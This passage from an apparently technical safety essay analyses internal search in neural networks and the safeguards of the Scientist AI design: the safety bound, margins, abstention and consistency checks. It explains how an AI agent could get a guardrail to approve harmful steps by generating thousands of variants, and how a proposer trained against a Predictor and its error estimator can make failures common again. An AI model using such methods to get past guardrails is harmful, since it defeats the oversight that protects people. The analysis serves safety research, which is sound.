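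Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where a player can place a piece on any empty square. They had access to the full reasoning of 14 of these models, and used another model to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves the player considered, the replies it expected and so on. They checked 140 of these trees against trees made by a person, and the two sets were very similar.

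In those 140 texts, the person counted 800 first moves, or about six per decision, but only 186 replies by the opponent and 164 moves beyond that. The models therefore didn't look past the first move for most of their candidates. Across the 14 models, the average maximum depth ranged from 1 to 3.5 moves. An earlier estimate for people playing the same game was four to six, but it came from fitting a model to their choices, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

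Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for this, looking further ahead had no detectable effect on winning. They then used each model's search trees to predict its moves in two ways. The shallow method rated only the position immediately after each candidate move. The deep method rated the positions at the ends of the tree and worked backward, assuming that both players would choose their best moves. The shallow method predicted every model's choices better. When only one method was right, it was the shallow one more than twice as often as the deep one.

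Chen and colleagues tested whether the text influenced the decision by deleting parts of it and having three of the models choose again. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of cases in the three models. When they put back only the passages about the move itself and its immediate effects, the choice changed less than 5% of the time. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

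Deleting the longest analysis of a rejected move changed the choice at most 1.2% of the time. A model that compared the moves fairly would also keep its choice after such a deletion, so this result doesn't show that the rejected moves were irrelevant. But two of the models usually chose the same move even when all their analysis of that move was deleted. They may have settled on it earlier, while describing the threats on the board, or found it again from the position alone.

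The clearest evidence that models consider several candidates comes from their written reasoning, and their choices are consistent with a shallow rating of each candidate. At the higher of two effort levels, GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more games, with no sign of the decline that strong selection by a poor scorer produces. However, it considered only about six candidates per decision, which may have been too few to cause a decline.

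### Rough bounds on the number of candidates

None of these studies measured the optimization strength of an internal search, but their results allow a rough estimate. The table lists how many candidates researchers found for one decision and how many the task allows. The chess figure of about 30 is a typical number of legal moves.

| System | Candidates found | Most the task allows |
|---|---|---|
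| Leela, one pass | 2 lines of play in some puzzles | about 30 first moves |
| Sokoban network, one move | 2 routes for a box in a specially built level | 4 directions at each square |
| Language model on a star graph, one pass | 1 branch | 10 branches |
| Written reasoning in four-in-a-row | about 6 first moves | 36 first moves |

Suppose a single scorer ranks these candidates, its errors on them are independent, and the top-ranked candidate becomes the output. Selection is then equivalent to best-of-n with the same number of candidates. The formula for KL divergence gives 0.2 for two candidates, 1.0 for six and 2.6 for 36, compared with 5.9 for 1,000. If the candidates are equally good, the winner's score is on average too high by 0.56, 1.27 and 2.1 standard deviations of the error, respectively, compared with 3.2 for 1,000.

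Under these assumptions, internal search is strong enough to produce ordinary overestimates, but it would rarely find a one-in-100,000 error unless training had made such errors more common.

Some of the assumptions make the estimate too high. The candidates may be near-duplicates, and Leela's forgotten puzzles show that a network's output doesn't always follow the best candidate it has found. The last column is also a very loose upper limit, because Leela gives a probability to every legal move, but nobody has shown that it looks ahead along 30 lines.

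Other assumptions could make the estimate far too low. One is that a network has to represent each candidate separately. A network that builds a path from local choices, as the Sokoban network does, can select among many more paths than it represents. Suppose a path has ten steps, with two equally good options at each step, and its rating is the sum of the ratings of its steps. Choosing the higher-rated option at each step finds the highest-rated of the 1,024 possible paths with ten comparisons.

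Many of those paths share steps, so this is weaker than choosing among 1,024 independent candidates. The winning path is overrated by $10 \times 0.56 = 5.6$ standard deviations of the error in one step. The error in a whole path has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, in the same units, so the overestimate is about 1.8 standard deviations for a path. Best-of-n produces the same overestimate with about 17 independent paths. With four options at each step, the same calculation gives 3.3 standard deviations, about the same as best-of-1,000. The Sokoban network doesn't add up ratings this neatly, and most squares offer it fewer than four sensible options. Still, the example shows how comparing a few options at each step could add up to strong selection.

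The limits on planning depth also don't rule out comparing many candidates at once. A network that could hold 256 candidates and compare them in pairs would need only eight rounds to find the highest-rated one. The star-graph experiments found a limit on how many dependent steps a model could complete, but they did not test how many candidates it could rate in parallel. Larger models did handle more branches, which suggests that breadth may grow with size more readily than depth.

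The rules of a game also limit the number of candidate moves, while a set of data has no fixed list of possible explanations. A network that proposes explanations might consider only the few it generates most readily, as the models did with moves in four-in-a-row, or it might build explanations from parts and search a much larger space.

The networks researchers understand best are much smaller than large language models, which have many billions of parameters. The Sokoban network in the 2024 study has 1.3 million, and Leela's has 109 million. Researchers have studied the large models mostly through their answers, their written reasoning and a few probes, so failing to find a wide search in them is weaker evidence than tracing a narrow one in the Sokoban network. Limits measured on today's models could also change with a different training curriculum, as the jump from five steps to at least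 15 shows.

A direct measurement would need to vary the amount of internal search without changing the weights. The Sokoban network comes closest to allowing this, because an experimenter can choose how many thinking steps it gets. At each setting, the experimenter could record how strongly the network favors the path it chooses and use an ordinary solver to check whether that path leaves the level solvable. If the decline beyond 16 steps comes from exploits, the network should choose bad paths because their activations have grown stronger than those of good paths it also represents. If it instead stops forming coherent plans, it is failing to handle an unfamiliar input.

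## Arguments about internal search in the Scientist AI design

Nobody has trained a full Scientist AI, so researchers can't probe one for internal search as they have probed chess and Sokoban networks. They can only use the design to reason about whether training would produce a network that ranks hypotheses internally, and whether the safeguards would catch that network's exploits.

### Why training might produce a network that searches

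Training keeps whatever changes to the weights lower the loss, regardless of how the network computes its answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training may therefore select a network that itself searches. A general procedure for generating and testing candidates can take less space to store than a separate response to every input, and it can work on inputs not seen in training.

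Suppose the Predictor has to determine whether 8,633 is prime. Memorizing the answer for every number would take far too much space, but a short procedure can try possible divisors until it finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A network that had learned this procedure would do well on numbers it had never seen.

A search for a number's divisors can't produce an exploit, because each candidate either divides the number evenly or doesn't. Explanations of a wet lawn have no such test, so a network comparing them would have to use learned ratings, which can be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried that a searching network would pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. An exploit doesn't require a different goal, because a network that looks only for the best explanation can still pick one that it rates too highly.

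Training may not produce internal search even if it would be useful. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out in one pass, and the searches found in networks so far have been narrow. The Scientist AI design partly lifts the limit on steps. The Explainer can draw several sets of statements for the Predictor to evaluate, so the system can compare many more candidates than fit in one pass.

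### False treasures

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues warns of "false treasures" because limited data often leave several theories equally plausible. Ordinary training lets a network assign all probability to one of them, since the others would fit the data no better. The network is then overconfident, and a planner searching for the best predicted outcome will tend to choose actions where this confidence is misplaced.

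For example, suppose an existing drug cures 60% of patients. For each of 20 new drugs, one theory predicts a 90% cure rate and an equally good theory predicts 10%. A model that picks one theory per drug at random will almost certainly predict 90% for at least one of them, and a planner will recommend that drug over the existing one. Averaging the theories gives 50% for every new drug, so the planner stays with the existing drug.

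Bengio and colleagues propose averaging as the remedy, but it works only if training has found both theories. They compare the task to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, where an explorer can never be sure of having found every peak. If the system has missed the pessimistic theory about a drug, its average is still 90%. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, which would help if someone has already thought of the missing one.

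False treasures could be a problem even for a Predictor that only reports probabilities and doesn't choose drugs. Bengio and colleagues warn that rare errors can grow when developers train a predictor on simulations from an overconfident model. Their 2025 design trains the inference machine on simulations from the world model, so the world model's errors could enter the inference machine's weights without any planner.

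### Direct and amortized optimization

One argument against applying the explicit-search results to neural networks relies on the difference between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer, such as a chess program's tree search, computes a new answer for each input. With more computing power, it can find answers unlike any it has produced before, including ones that exploit its scorer. An amortized optimizer learns from earlier solutions and generalizes from them. More computing power helps it match the distribution it is learning, so its behavior should stay fairly close to its training data, and its main risk is generalizing badly.

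This fits much of the evidence from trained networks, such as the AlphaZero defenses that mostly faded on unfamiliar boards. It also fits the Scientist AI's training objective, whose optimum is the posterior.

Direct and amortized optimization can occur in the same system. A network trained to reproduce a set of solutions may do so most accurately by learning the search that produced them, in which case amortized training would create a direct optimizer inside the network. The phrase "learning a distribution" describes what training rewards but doesn't specify how the network achieves it. Developers can also combine the two kinds of optimization deliberately, as in AlphaGo, which uses a network to guide a tree search.

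If developers use the extra computing power to generate more training examples, the training data will cover more of the cases that a direct search would have reached. Bengio and colleagues expect computing power, not data, to limit training in the 2025 design, because the world model can keep generating examples. If a learned likelihood overrates some theories, a larger supply of examples will include more of those theories, and a network that fits the examples closely will learn the error.

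The same paper notes that a developer can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer by changing its "temperature", which controls how strongly it favors high scores. In the wet-grass example, sampling in proportion to the faulty scores gave the burst pipe a 43% probability. Raising each score to the 20th power before sampling increases that to 89%. The network would still be an amortized sampler, but it would behave much like best-of-n.

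### Whether a network would exploit its own ratings

Another argument concerns designs in which an actor looks for plans that a grader will rate highly. The actor succeeds as much by finding the grader's mistakes as by finding good plans, so the two parts work against each other. The grader would have to avoid being fooled by any plan a capable actor could think of. According to this argument, a sensible agent wouldn't be built this way. For example, an agent that wanted to make diamonds would avoid plans that merely inflated its own estimate of how many it would make. Training therefore need not produce an actor that maximizes a grader's output, and may well favor something else.

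Ordinary training does provide some pressure of this kind for a network that estimates probabilities. Suppose the network's internal comparison often picks overrated hypotheses, so its top choice is correct only half the time. If it reports 99% confidence in that choice, its average logarithmic loss is 2.3. If it learns to report 50%, the loss falls to 0.69. Training would thus teach the network to discount its high ratings, much as Smith and Winkler's remedy does.

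The network can learn this discount only where training reveals the mistake. Self-play seldom revealed KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones, and the data may never reveal that an explanation is mistaken.

A direct goal does not entirely solve the problem either. An agent whose goal is to make diamonds still depends on a learned concept of a diamond. If it looks for cheaper production methods, it may find one that introduces impurities and have to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond. Its search has then led it to a borderline case, where mistakes are most likely. An agent that reflects on this might hold back, but it needs some reason to distrust its first judgment. A network that ranks hypotheses in a single pass may have no second judgment to compare with the first.

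Depending on how developers train it, the Explainer in the Scientist AI can be rewarded for the Predictor's mistakes. If developers reward statements that bring the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior, the Explainer and the Predictor have the same objective. But a reward for making the Predictor confident also rewards the Explainer when that confidence is mistaken. The 2025 suggestion to seek short explanations that reduce uncertainty could have either effect.

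### Limited computing power and cheap search

Bengio and colleagues also argue in the 2025 paper that a Scientist AI is unlikely to contain a hidden agent, for two reasons. First, a theory with hidden goals needs a longer description, which lowers its prior probability. Second, the inference network never has enough computing power to be fully accurate, so any computation used for something other than prediction, such as planning a takeover, makes its predictions worse somewhere. Training should therefore remove such computation.

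This is a reasonable argument against an elaborate secret plan, because such a plan contributes nothing to ordinary predictions. It is much weaker against an internal search for explanations, because comparing a few explanations can improve predictions enough to justify the extra computation. Pressure to save computation would then favor a small search over both a large search and no search.

A search that uses little compute compares few candidates, which limits exploits, but it may also rate them crudely. Under the earlier assumptions, the top-rated of 1,000 candidates is overrated by an average of 3.2 standard deviations of the error, and the top-rated of eight by 1.4. If the low-compute ratings used for the eight have errors about 2.3 times as large, both top candidates are overrated by the same amount on average. The Sokoban network learned a low-compute rating of this sort.

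Saving computation could also remove an internal check that catches exploits. Suppose one query in 100,000 leads to an exploit, and each exploit adds 4.6 to the loss. A check that caught all of them would lower the average loss by 0.000046. If the network could use the same computation to lower the average loss on ordinary queries by 0.001, training would favor that use, because the reduction is more than 20 times larger. The network would become more accurate on average but remain just as easy to exploit.

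The pressure also weakens as developers add computing power. A larger network can run wider searches and better checks, and we can't tell from this argument alone which would grow faster.

### The 2026 safety bound

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, whatever happens inside it. Their safety argument therefore doesn't require the Predictor to be free of internal search.

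A developer specifies a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a limit on how much the system may raise the odds of that event. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise those odds by more than the limit, compared with withholding every answer. The correct posterior supplies the estimates of harm, so the argument doesn't cover hazards that the posterior misses.

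Now sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. The theorem is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor at training step } t) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

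The proof starts with the dangerous share in each band, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training. Training multiplies this share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so afterward it is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. Since this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over all bands. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, for example, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

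The hard part is showing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which can happen only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of making each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

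Bengio and colleagues offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, a single fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million underestimated the harm of flattering messages in general, and this was enough to let the chatbot through, at least one in a million would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but they argue that it would have to be rare among Predictors with similar losses and would tend to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned.

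They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training could therefore favor dangerous Predictors only by accident, because they have some feature that it favors for another reason. The "python" experiment shows how training can spread a harmful habit that its scorer happens to favor, although the Scientist AI's objective should be much harder to satisfy with wrong answers.

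Nobody can directly compute either number. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band of losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The test is also difficult because random weights almost never produce a loss as low as a trained network's, so simple sampling would miss the bands that matter most.

The reply to the worry about inner optimizers follows from the same reasoning. Causing the specified harm requires a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, whether the mistakes come from an internal optimizer, an ordinary approximation error or a hypothesis about a hidden agent. The theorem counts Predictors that show this pattern, regardless of the cause. We can therefore learn little from it about whether a network ranks hypotheses internally or how often it selects overrated ones.

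Bengio and colleagues' safety argument explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An ordinary exploit can easily be such a mistake. For example, if a guardrail's internal search overrates an innocent explanation for an order of laboratory chemicals, the guardrail may approve a dangerous order without having a hidden goal or making related mistakes elsewhere. Such an exploit makes the Predictor less accurate, but the safety argument isn't meant to prevent it.

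If the harmful event were "a dangerous order gets through", the theorem would still hold, but many Predictors might make at least one such mistake, so $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be too large for the bound to be useful.

A person or AI agent outside the Predictor could also exploit its uncoordinated mistakes to cause coordinated harm. Suppose the Predictor, used as a guardrail, wrongly approves one in 10,000 dangerous requests at random. An AI agent that generates 10,000 variants of each step in a harmful plan has about a 63% chance of getting at least one variant of a given step approved. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor to future work.

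### Average accuracy under selection

The paper's other main argument, about accuracy, has to provide the protection from ordinary exploits. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned with unjustified confidence. For a tolerance $\rho$, they count a query as a failure if the Predictor's probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the correct posterior probability is more than $\rho$ away from that extreme. With $\rho = 0.1$, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the correct probability is below 90%.

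The Scientist AI proposal includes a proof that the share of failures approaches zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on queries drawn from the distribution it will be used on. The proposal also includes the caveat that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries.

A proposer that favors high-scoring statements can make those rare queries common. Suppose the Predictor rates 11 in every 100,000 statements above 95%, and that ten of those ratings are correct and one is a failure. The failure rate is then 0.001%. If developers train the proposer to produce only statements rated above 95%, without changing their relative frequencies, one in every 11 proposals is a failure, or about 9%. That rate is about 9,000 times as high, even though the Predictor is the same.

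The effect is worse on hard questions, where few statements deserve high confidence. If only one statement in a million deserves a rating above 95% and the failure rate stays the same, 10 of every 11 proposals are failures.

More generally, if selection makes no query more than $W$ times as common as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of $W$. For best-of-n, $W$ is at most $n$, so an internal search over eight candidates would raise the failure rate at most eightfold, and rare failures would stay rare. Average accuracy protects well against weak selection, but little against a proposer trained for a long time to find high ratings.

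This doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem. The theorem's query distribution is meant to describe the queries the system actually receives, so it can include the proposer's statements. But the theorem's assumption may then fail, because as training makes the Predictor more accurate, the proposer may also get better at finding its remaining mistakes. If mistakes become ten times rarer but the proposer becomes ten times as likely to find each one, the failure rate stays the same. The assumption holds only if training corrects mistakes faster than the proposer finds new ones.

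The convergence that the paper describes also applies to each query separately. For example, if training corrects a numbered list of queries in order, every query eventually gets the right answer, but at any moment before the end, a thorough search can find one that training hasn't reached. Ruling out exploits would require a bound on the largest error among all the queries the search can reach.

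A single overrated statement can change the final answer a lot. In the earlier example, a conjecture had a 95% chance of being true if its proof sketch was sound and 30% otherwise. If the sketch has a 50% chance of being sound, the averaged answer should be 62.5%. If the Predictor gives the sketch 99%, the answer rises to about 94%. Training an Explainer to reduce uncertainty would tend to favor that sketch, even though most of the reduction comes from the Predictor's mistake.

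#### Safety margins and abstention

Bengio and colleagues propose leaving a margin for error and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. For example, if the guardrail may allow at most a 5% chance of harm and the Predictor is usually accurate to within two percentage points, it should approve only actions rated below 3%. This margin catches ordinary errors near the limit, but not a case where the Predictor gives a 0.1% chance of harm and the correct figure is 20%. The Predictor's usual accuracy is again an average over queries, and selection favors the queries where its error is larger.

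Abstaining under high uncertainty has a similar weakness, because an overconfident Predictor's uncertainty estimates are too low. The system needs a separate estimate of how wrong the Predictor might be. The 2025 paper suggests calculating confidence intervals for the Predictor's probabilities, and the 2026 paper mentions a dedicated error estimator as future work.

Such an estimator could help a great deal. Suppose it flags 90% of the failures in the example above, along with 5% of the statements that deserve their high ratings. If the system withholds every flagged statement, failures fall from 9% of the proposals to about 1%. But if developers then train the proposer to get statements past both the Predictor and the estimator, failures can become common again, as happened when researchers retrained their adversary against the improved KataGo.

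Bengio and colleagues also suggested in 2025 that the system could repair a weakness during use by generating explanations and artificial examples related to a suspicious query, then using them to revise its estimate. This would direct extra computation to the statement found through selection, which may never have come up in ordinary training. The repair would work well if the examples included an exact calculation or reliable evidence, but it could reinforce the mistake if the same faulty ratings determined which examples counted as correct.

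#### Consistency checks

The 2026 design also penalizes the Predictor for probabilities that contradict one another. For example, a proof sketch can't be more likely to be sound than any of its steps. If the Predictor gives the sketch 99% but one of its steps only 93%, at least one figure is wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explanation that merely looks plausible will tend to violate such constraints, so the Predictor would be penalized for overrating it.

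This makes isolated exploits harder, because the rating of an overrated statement now has to be consistent with the ratings of many related statements. But small errors in the same direction can pass the check. Suppose the sketch has ten independent steps, each with a 93.3% chance of being correct, so that the whole sketch has about a 50% chance. If the Predictor gives each step 99.9%, the sketch gets 99%. These ratings are consistent with each other, but the sketch is overrated by about 49 percentage points even though each step is overrated by less than seven.

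A search for convincing explanations could favor sketches made of such steps, since these are the mistakes that pass the check. Adding more checks of the same kind would make these mistakes rarer but might not eliminate them. Linking the steps to something the Predictor doesn't rate itself would help more. If a proof checker rejects one step, that step's probability falls to zero, and consistency then requires the Predictor to lower its rating of the whole sketch.
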